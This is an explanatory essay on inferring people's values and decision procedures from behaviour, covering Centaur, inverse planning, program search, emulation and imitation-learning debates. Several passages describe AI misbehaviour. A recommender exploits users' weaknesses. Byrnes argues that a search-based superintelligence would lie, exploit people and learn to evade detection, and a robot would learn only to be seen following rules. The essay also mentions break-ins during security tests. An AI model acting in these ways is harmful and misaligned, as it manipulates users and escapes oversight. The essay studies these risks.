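V(o) is how much a person values an outcome o, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much she thinks o improves her prospects for another outcome, x. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. She believes it lowers her risk of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and avoiding flu is worth 100 points to her. The vaccination is then worth 6 points to her, even if she does not value the injection for its own sake. A method that infers only that Miriam likes being vaccinated could not predict that she would also avoid a colleague with flu.

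Inferring the procedure might help with decisions that a person's record doesn't cover, such as whether Ines would want a ventilator. But de Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. The method would also require knowing how Ines weighs her faith against her independence, and she may never have had to choose between them.

### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur, which the Columbia researchers tried as a digital twin, relies on a large amount of data instead of a hand-written planner. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, computing the loss only on the participants' choices, so Centaur is trained purely to imitate them. Its developers hope that a model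 that predicts people's choices in so many experiments will help psychologists work towards a unified theory of the mind.

The table compares Centaur's average loss per response with that of the original Llama and of cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
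| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a loss of 0.56. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The cognitive model fitted to choices between two options was of little use for predicting choices among three, where random guessing would give a loss of 1.10. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it, although its training did not include response times.

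### Whether Centaur models thinking

Predicting someone's next choice from her previous ones is much easier than producing a whole sequence of choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap after 50 turns. Suppose a player notices a few turns later, switches once, and otherwise always repeats her choice. Over 100 turns, a model that always predicts a repeat will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the model plays the game itself, it will never switch, because it follows the same habit procedure that could explain Ines's saline orders.

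When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. In this test, the choices to be predicted came from a learning formula, not from people. But Centaur also did badly on a test with human data, a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It made many more errors than people did, and it predicted their choices less well than a purpose-built model did.

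Results can also depend on the measure. In a game about exploring unfamiliar options, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned about as many points (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues used the same game but measured how choices changed from turn to turn. People chose the better option more often as the game went on, while Centaur showed no comparable improvement.

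Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. For the four tasks on which it had done best, they replaced the instructions with one to choose the letter J every time. A model that used the new instruction would have predicted J and fitted the real participants badly. Centaur still fitted them better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When the researchers removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur fitted participants better with the original text, so it was also using some information besides their past choices.

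This matters when predicting what a person would do if the situation changed. If the hospital told Ines to buy only from Southern, she would obey, but a model that continued the pattern of her past orders would still predict that she would buy from Northern.

Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than any person and respond faster. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same design could fit almost any regular data, including data from a species that remembered long lists better than short ones, a pattern that a theory of human memory ought to rule out.

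Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial player's moves only 35 per cent of the time. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people, but not that the same method would have failed on data from another species.

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur has only ever done one task, finishing stories about people taking part in experiments. That is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of how people think. But a stand-in for Ines that only finished stories about her could still be useful, as long as the stories stayed accurate when her circumstances changed.

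Accurately predicting people's choices also doesn't show which mechanism produced them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of a standard learning task without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a small model to write out its reasoning before predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles. This model was about as accurate as one trained the same way as Centaur, with a mean squared error of 0.0148 compared with 0.0155.

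When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices that always maximised the expected payment, the model's written reasoning changed to match, so the reasoning reflected the data. But the human data combined the choices of many people, who may have chosen the same gamble for different reasons. An explanation that helps to predict their choices might not describe what any of them thought.

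### Searching for programs

A model like Centaur can help researchers find a readable description of the procedure behind people's choices. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, participants chose the product with more good ratings and followed the most reliable expert only if there was a tie. Written as a program, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

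The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but the program had not. In these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. A program that took a weighted average of the two rules fitted as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The earlier program had scored 181.7.

Castro and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search with a system called CogFunSearch. As Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) explain in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, a language model proposes changes to candidate programs, and the system favours those that give a high probability to the recorded behaviour. Repeating this many times can produce programs that no psychologist had thought of.

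*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to rock-paper-scissors. The 411 people in the data played long games against simple computer opponents, whose habits a careful player could exploit. The search rewarded programs for being simple as well as accurate. The program it found for people tracks which moves have paid off and what the opponent tends to do next. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a more detailed model of the opponent, which may explain why Gemini won more often. Wang and colleagues warn that such programs may not match the real causes of behaviour.

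A search that rewards only a good fit can also find programs that rely on information the person didn't yet have, such as the outcome of the choice being predicted. Kwon and colleagues check for this by altering the later data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. They also remove redundant settings, because if a higher learning rate and a lower sensitivity to reward produce the same choices, we can't learn much about the person from either number. Their programs still fitted better than standard models in tests of planning, learning and memory.

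### Several programs for one mistake

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, searched for the procedures behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to paint the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to paint the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

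For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle correctly and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would make the person's mistake. They ran each edited program and kept it if it produced the same wrong grid, allowing up to two squares of difference on all but the smallest grids. After excluding likely mouse slips and copied grids, they reproduced 49.1 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers, using fifteen attempts per error. The programs they kept were usually shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs, which suggests that people often settle for a rule that is too simple.

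The method found a median of two distinct programs per error it could reproduce. Suppose a puzzle turns a single coloured square into a three-by-three block of a new colour, but somebody leaves the centre in its old colour. The resulting grid is the same whether she thought the rule changes only the background or drew the outline and left out the step that fills it in.

LeGris and colleagues also tested the method on 148 artificial errors for which they knew the true program. When allowed enough edits, the method found a program that reproduced the error in every case except one, but it found the true program only about two thirds of the time. Different procedures can therefore produce the same behaviour, just as different reward functions can.

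More observations can settle some of these cases. A grid with the rarest shape on the left would separate people who look for the rightmost shape from those who look for the rarest, and a run of late deliveries would help show whether Ines is acting from habit or comparing her options. But if two procedures give the same answer in every situation, answers alone can't distinguish them. Researchers would need other evidence, such as how long people take, what they say while they work, or recordings of their brain activity.

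A program can reproduce a human error without being specific to human thinking. The method also reproduced 52 to 63 per cent of the errors made by two language models, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Classifiers trained to tell from the programs whether a person or a model had made an error could not do so reliably for the more accurate models.

### Compared with plain imitation

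The table compares what researchers have shown with each method. Centaur appears under imitation because of how it was trained.

| | Imitation | Inverse planning | Program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Millions of choices for Centaur | One to three walks, plus a hand-written planner | One wrong answer for each ARC error, plus the correct program; thousands of choices in other studies |
| Range of tasks | 160 experiments and some new ones | A small map with a few restaurants | One kind of task at a time |
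| New situations | Good predictions with new stories and options, but poor play after a reversal | Explanations similar to people's, but no test on real choices | Good predictions of held-out choices in the same task |
| What people can inspect | The predictions, but not readily the reasons | A number for each want, belief and flaw | Readable code, though several programs may fit |

Many researchers expect a recovered procedure to work better than an imitator in new situations, but this is still mostly conjecture. The card-sorting test supports it, since a purpose-built model beat Centaur there, but in the test with three options the cognitive model failed and Centaur did not. An explicit procedure helps only if it is close to the right one. If Ines compares suppliers but the model infers that she orders out of habit, it will confidently predict the wrong order as soon as Northern's deliveries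 are late.

Records of unusual months are therefore valuable. One order Ines placed during a drivers' strike could reveal more about her procedure than three years of ordinary orders. But no study has recovered the procedure behind a real person's major decisions, such as whether to move for a job. Studies have so far succeeded with games, puzzles and simple choices, where researchers can repeat the task and know what information each person had.

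### Deciding which steps are mistakes

Suppose a search finds that Ines does compare delivery records, but adds two points to Northern's score. She might be biased towards what is familiar, or she might be loyal because Northern's owner once drove through snow to bring her supplies during a shortage. The program is the same in both cases, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. Someone still has to decide whether the two points reflect what she wants or a flaw in her reasoning.

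Evans and colleagues make this decision when they treat the full value of each meal as what the walker wants and the temptation of the doughnut as a flaw. Most people trying to eat less sugar would agree. But someone who thinks pleasures are best enjoyed as they come could accept the same numbers and say that Ines was right to go in.

ARC puzzles avoid the difficulty because their designers decided which answers were correct. Even so, 1.7 per cent of the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues reproduced came from rules that fitted every example. Those people may have reasoned well but found a different rule from the designer's. Nobody has set the correct answers for Ines's life, so there is no correct program to compare with a program of her choices.

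A good model of her procedure could still help estimate her informed preferences, because researchers could correct a false belief in the model and see what choices it then predicts. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will hardly affect his health. An accurate model of him can predict that he would stop if he knew the truth. But it can't determine whether an AI should buy him the cigarettes he wants now or refuse because he would not want them if he knew more, and De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

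### Exploiting known weaknesses

A system that knows a person's flaws can also use them against her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this with a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to her preferences, such as its genre, and five to her weaknesses, such as its use of cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes it is:

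e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R measures how far the video is from her preferences, and Δ_p measures how far it is from the tricks that work on her. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² more to her than whatever else she would have done. This value doesn't depend on Δ_p, so the tricks make her more likely to watch without making the video any better for her. The table shows the calculation for two invented videos.

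| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she finishes it | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A documentary she would enjoy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | 5 |
| A weaker one full of cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender designed to get viewers to finish videos will choose cliffhangers. In the simulation, such a recommender with complete information about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off on average. One that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them about 3 points better off.

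Recommenders that started with only part of this information learned the rest from users' reactions. At first, the one that started with users' preferences did the least harm and the one that started with their weaknesses did the most. The former became more harmful as it learned the users' weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to have information about people's preferences than about their irrationalities. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong says this holds at every level of power and alignment.

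This conclusion follows partly from the simulation's assumptions that the tricks have no value to the user and that the harmful recommenders optimise only for whether she finishes the video. A system designed for her welfare could use the same knowledge to help her, for instance by suggesting a route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. But companies often reward their systems for engagement, and a model built to help Ines resist temptation could later help an advertiser tempt her. Plain imitation carries this danger too, since a system that can predict how people will react can also learn to manipulate them.

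The warning poses a problem for inverse planning, which must estimate Ines's weakness for doughnuts to discover that she would rather eat at the café. The alternative, asking people directly and labelling their answers as preferences, brings back the problems of stated preference. A developer could instead use the estimate to work out what she wants, and pass only her wants to the system that recommends her lunch. But if that system is rewarded when she accepts its suggestions, it can learn her weaknesses again from her reactions, as the simulated recommender did.

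## Copying the way a person learns

Suppose Ines had taken the job in the other city some years before her accident. She hated the budgets at first, then found she was good at them, and after three years she wanted to run a larger hospital. A model trained only on her messages from before the move would still predict that she dislikes budgets and prefers to stay put. A program that captured how she chose her saline supplier could go out of date in the same way.

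The company could retrain its model every month, which would keep it only slightly out of date for as long as Ines kept writing. But a copy that works alone for years, or at a hundred times her speed, gets no new messages from her, so to remain a copy of her it would have to change as she would have changed.

### Emulating one person by degrees

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) starts from a thought experiment. If somebody could scan Ines's brain in full detail and run it on a computer, the result would be an emulation, a program that reproduces how a particular mind works as well as what it does. It would learn as she does, and Wyeth expects it would still care about her. He makes four claims about such emulations.

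| Claim | What it means | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident |
| Strong sufficiency | An emulation can share its original's goals almost perfectly | Roughly true for some people but not others |
| Weak necessity | It is very hard to build a smarter system that shares a typical person's goals, except around an emulation of her | Part of his main hypothesis |
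| Strong necessity | Only an emulation can share her goals perfectly | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

The necessity claims depend on the idea that a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, in which case working out what she wants would require running something close to it. Values also often refer to the person who has them. For instance, Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems himself, not just have them solved. He knows of no rigorous proof for or against his position.

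Since nobody can yet scan a brain this way, Wyeth proposes using imitation to get closer to an emulation. Researchers would record Ines's brain and body along with her actions, and train a model to predict those actions. At first the model would get recordings from the moment of each decision, when her brain has almost finished making the choice, so the model could nearly read the choice from the recording. The researchers would then use recordings from earlier and earlier, perhaps a second before the decision, then a minute, then an hour. The model would have to work out more and more of what happens between the recording and the decision.

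The brain recordings are meant to guard against Yudkowsky's actress, the predictor that plays people without being like them. One run of a simulation of Ines produces one reply she might write, but training scores the model on the probability it gave to the reply she did write. If that probability is one in a thousand, estimating it to within about 10 per cent by simulation takes around 100,000 runs. Training might therefore favour a cleverer predictor that finds the probability some other way, and such a predictor could have aims of its own. If the recordings make her reply almost certain, one run is usually enough, and the cleverer predictor loses its advantage. Wyeth would also train the model from scratch instead of adapting a large language model, so that a failed copy would probably not be much smarter than Ines.

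Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is that the recordings must capture everything outside Ines that affects her next action, or the model will have to predict the outside world too. If a colleague might walk in with a question, for example, a model of Ines must also model the colleague. Training would therefore need a very carefully controlled environment, and he is unsure how hard that would be to arrange.

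The emulation would also have to accept correction until it was complete, and after that it would tend to drift away from Ines unless it kept studying her. Wyeth expects emulations to be much less efficient than systems trained in the usual way, so his plan works best if governments can pause more dangerous kinds of AI. He reports no experiment testing the proposal.

### The altruist, the parent and the friend

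People serve one another's interests without emulating one another, which seems to count against the claim that emulation is necessary. Wyeth accepts truly selfless altruists as a possible counterexample, since they might share the same goals, though he suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world. Parents care about their children, but he argues that much of the agreement between them comes from parents shaping what their children value. Close friends also agree on a good deal, but Wyeth counts friendship in his favour because he thinks its closeness consists largely in how well each friend can simulate the other.

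The comparison with friendship gives Wyeth less support than he needs, because Ines's best friend can look after her interests well with only a rough idea of how her mind works. A commenter on the proposal also objected that any powerful system with goals would build an accurate model of the people it dealt with, even if it meant to harm them. Wyeth replied that an aligned system would put its model of the person at the centre of its decisions. That is a real difference in how the system uses the model, but even a very accurate model doesn't guarantee that the system will use it well.

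Other commenters doubted that emulating a person would be enough to make an AI safe. One had met a charming chief executive who seemed almost completely amoral, and argued that a faithful emulation of him would be as dangerous as he is and have more power. Wyeth suggests emulating many people so that the rest could restrain the bad ones. He considers this risk much smaller than the risk from unaligned AI.

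Another commenter pointed out that his own values had changed in ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge from him. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. Ines may approve at 50 of how her values have changed, but that doesn't show that she would have approved at 35. Even a perfect copy of how she learns would leave open whether it should follow her values at 35 or at 50.

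### Learning to play and learning to improve

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, doubts that imitation can capture learning at all. In a 2025 exchange with Wyeth, he used the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. A network can easily learn to predict the moves AlphaZero makes at one stage of its training, but Byrnes asked whether a network could also learn to improve as AlphaZero does.

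Byrnes described a test in which AlphaZero stops training at a chess rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster. A second network trains on the full record of AlphaZero's rise from beginner to that level, and then its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen. With more practice, AlphaZero would reach 3,500, far beyond any human player, but Byrnes felt sure that the second network would not get there if left to run.

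*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why. A learner such as AlphaZero changes its weights over millions of steps, and a network trained to imitate it has to reproduce the effect of those changes with fixed weights. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the learner's learning rule and run it. Training a real network finds only the closest match that fixed weights allow. It might produce a good imitation of someone today, and of the same person after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it could imitate the learning itself well enough to follow someone who spends years building a new field.

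Developers could add a separate learning method to the imitator, but Byrnes argued that they would then lose the safety argument for pure imitation. If a program learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts and then continues to learn by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. Similarly, a copy of Ines that learned from whatever raised the pharmacy's profits might start with her scruples and lose them.

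Wyeth replied that he did not want to add a second objective. He argued that because a person learns, a good enough imitation of her should learn the way she does. His model's weights would keep changing, and training by imitation would teach it how to change them. He agreed that the chess claim was false for a frozen network like today's, but he thought a future imitator could pass the test if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. He also conceded that a copy might not stay faithful for a thousand years, since nobody has lived long enough to show what a faithful copy would do.

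Byrnes came to see this as a search through a family of learning methods for the one that matches the person, and he accepted that it could work in principle. But he notes that in practice, even ambitious searches of this kind choose among options that can be specified in about 100 bits, far fewer than the code of a learning method requires. He later wrote in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that the two of them had not resolved their disagreement.

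### Evidence on whether models can learn to learn

Language models already learn something from the text in front of them without changing their weights, and they can write notes to themselves. Byrnes thinks they can learn only a limited amount this way. He proposes an experiment, which nobody has run, of training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed and then giving it the textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because each idea depends on earlier ones and the model has to work them all out again for every word it writes. Some commenters replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, which would make the next step easier.

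A commenter also cited a study in which a network was trained to imitate the training history of a reinforcement learning system on control tasks, and then seemed to learn faster than that system had. But the network's training data may have included the system's later, better attempts, in which case the network had only copied a skill the system had already learned. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph. Byrnes suggested a fairer test, in which researchers cut off the record while the system is still improving and check whether the network exceeds the best performance in that record.

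Opinions differ on how soon AI systems will learn continually by any method. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, and that it would undermine safety research that assumes frozen weights. Achieving continual learning would not show that imitation alone can teach a model to learn, because developers also train current models by reinforcement learning.

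### Building in the drives behind kindness

Byrnes would start earlier, with the drives that make people care about one another. In his account, the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, and food good when we are hungry. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* focuses on one part of it, which he calls Approval Reward. When Ines is talking to Marta, Ines feels good if Marta seems pleased and bad if Marta seems upset. Later, the same signal arises when Ines only imagines what Marta would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

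Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so Ines still feels ashamed of a bad plan when she hides it from Marta. An ordinary reward for good behaviour works differently. If a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees it following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be seen following them.

Approval Reward also affects how people's desires change. A machine that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it is more likely to succeed if the goal never changes. Byrnes argues that people mostly want to have the desires their friends and heroes would admire, which can include the desire to be open to change. So Ines can come to enjoy budgets without feeling that somebody has tampered with her.

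Nobody yet knows how to build this drive into an AI. Byrnes suspects that it comes from a small set of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but he has not worked out all the details. An AI would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. If the plan succeeded, it would produce a new mind that cared what Ines thought, not a copy of her. Byrnes traces status-seeking and avoiding blame to the same drive, so this mind might also care too much about looking good, and might well write Karl's email about the doctor's handwriting.

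### The case that other systems would be ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that a superintelligent AI without such drives would lie and exploit people whenever that served its goals. An AI that could run companies or found new sciences could not be choosing its actions at random, so it must have some way of finding the few that work. He thinks only two ways are plausible in practice. The AI may search for actions that would achieve its goals, or it may copy people who already know what to do.

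A system that searches for ways to achieve a result will use whatever works. If it is told that lying is bad, it learns to avoid getting caught. A system that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless. But Byrnes believes that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out.

To show why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for centuries and expecting new sciences when it opens. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only testing ideas by their results could keep the models on track for so long, and that what they had learned from people would gradually count for less. Suppose the models start with a body of human text and every year add the same amount of their own selected work as there was human text at the start. After 99 years, human text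 makes up 1 per cent of the total.

One commenter replied that developers could continue to train the models' character, for example by keeping it at a tenth of all training however long the box was closed. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI might do the same. People also learn from surprises, which is neither copying nor pursuing a result, so Byrnes's two explanations may not be the only ones.

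Byrnes's argument is strongest for systems that learn alone for very long periods with a fixed test of success, and much less certain for systems whose developers keep correcting them. Discoveries by language models that went far beyond human data would not refute it, because he allows that such models might make them if they relied more on searching for results. He expects this reliance on search would make them ruthless. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests are some evidence for that, though those models had not learned alone for such long periods.

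### Treating the user as a running program

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has a plan, called physicalist superimitation, for an AI to find out what its user is trying to achieve and then pursue it more capably than the user can. The AI's theories of the world would include claims about which programs the world is running, and a person's mind would count as one of these programs. The AI would look for a program that helped bring the AI into existence, identify that program as the user, and infer its goal.

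The plan is "physicalist" because it starts from the world rather than from an agent's observations. Standard theories of ideal agents define goals over the agent's own observations. But Ines can want fewer people to die of malaria in places she will never see, and an AI that recorded only what she sees could miss that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. Kosoy thinks there is a way round this, which is to credit a person with a goal only if she pursues it unusually well and the goal is simple to describe. In a simplified form:

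score = −log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well) − length of the goal in bits

Suppose Ines decides on each of 40 days whether to order saline, and on 36 of them she makes the right choice for keeping the pharmacy in stock. Under the random policies, a coin toss determines each day's choice. The lengths of the first two goals in the table are invented, and the third goal is the first plus a list of her four exceptions.

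| Possible goal | Credit for skill (bits) | Length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saline in stock | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Run out of saline | 0 | 11 | −11 |
| Make exactly these 40 choices | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The method rules out the opposite goal because almost anyone choosing by coin toss would do at least as well as Ines at running out of saline. It also treats her four exceptions as mistakes, whereas an imitator would copy them. But if a six-bit rule, such as a habit of favouring Northern, accounts for all four, the third goal needs only 16 bits and scores 24, so the method counts those choices as intended. The method therefore filters out noise but can treat a systematic error as a goal.

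Readers of Kosoy's work found further problems. One noted that a very capable planner can be a short program. If the random policies are weighted towards short programs, as they are in Kosoy's theory, such a planner would be rated as having little skill. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version to take computing time into account as well. Another reader doubted a conjecture that behaviour could determine a goal uniquely. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, because two goals can be identical except in situations that the person never enters. For Ines, intensive care was such a situation until the van hit her. Kosoy has said that most of the work on the underlying theory remains to be done.

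### Imitation as a search for the shortest explanation

Ortega (2026) is more hopeful about imitation. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, he argues that to imitate a pattern is to find a short program that generates it. A short program can't list everything Ines has done, so it has to capture whatever produces her behaviour. If that includes learning, a good enough imitator will learn too. Researchers who search for programs behind people's choices have a similar aim, but they look for programs a person can read.

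His ideal agent considers every program that could produce a whole history of actions and observations, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It updates these weights on what it observes, but not on its own actions. Suppose a copy of Ines gives equal weight to a cautious Ines, who declines 80 per cent of offers, and a bold one, who declines 20 per cent. The copy picks an action at random from its forecast and declines. If it counted that as evidence about her, the weight on the cautious Ines would rise to 80 per cent, and to 94 per cent after a second refusal, although the real Ines had done nothing. Ortega's rule prevents this by leaving the weights equal after the copy's own refusals.

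He proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's actions and the ones it is meant to copy has a limit:

total expected KL divergence ≤ r × (−ln w)

Here w is the weight that the agent first gives to the true program, and r is the highest odds that the agent acts instead of observing the person. The agent can therefore make only finitely many large errors, but there may be a huge number of them. If the shortest program for Ines takes a million bits and a fair coin decides who acts, the limit is about 693,000 nats. The theorem then allows up to about 35 million occasions, on average, when the two sets of probabilities differ by more than 0.1. A single bad decision about a ventilator would matter more than millions of errors in copying her greetings.

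The proof also assumes that the agent cannot tell in advance whether it or the person will act. Otherwise, it might learn how Ines behaves on her turns and still behave differently on its own. No computer can run the ideal agent, and Ortega says that his results are not safety guarantees. Byrnes would accept much of this, since he agrees that an ideal imitator could copy a learner, but he and Ortega disagree about how far results for the ideal agent apply to networks that people can build.

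### What each route requires

| | What researchers must know first | What they could test today | Human flaws in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth's emulation | How to copy a learner so that it stays accurate while it learns | Predicting simple choices from delayed brain recordings | All of hers, along with her ability to outgrow them |
| Byrnes's social drives | How the brain produces these drives, and how to build them into an AI | Parts of the brain theory, and simple versions in small agents | Status-seeking and avoiding blame, but not her particular errors |
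| Kosoy's superimitation | A theory of agents that is mostly unfinished | Theorems and toy examples | Systematic errors that look like goals |
| Ortega's universal imitation | How to approximate a calculation that no computer can carry out | Whether a network trained on a learner's history keeps improving | Any that belong to the program behind her behaviour |

Byrnes's chess test, or the version with a shortened record, would be inexpensive and would help evaluate both Wyeth's plan and Ortega's. If copies kept improving after the record stopped, Byrnes's main objection would be much weaker. Success would still not show that a copy could follow a change in what someone wants, because a chess player's goal stays the same. A closer test would be to record people for several years as they took up new careers, train a model on the early part of the record, and check whether it predicted which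 of them came to like the work.

An AI with social drives would care whether Ines approved, but she would have to be able to tell it what she thought. While she is unconscious, only a copy of her or an estimate of her goals could show what she in particular would want. Wyeth's method would need recordings of her brain from before the accident, but the company has only her messages.
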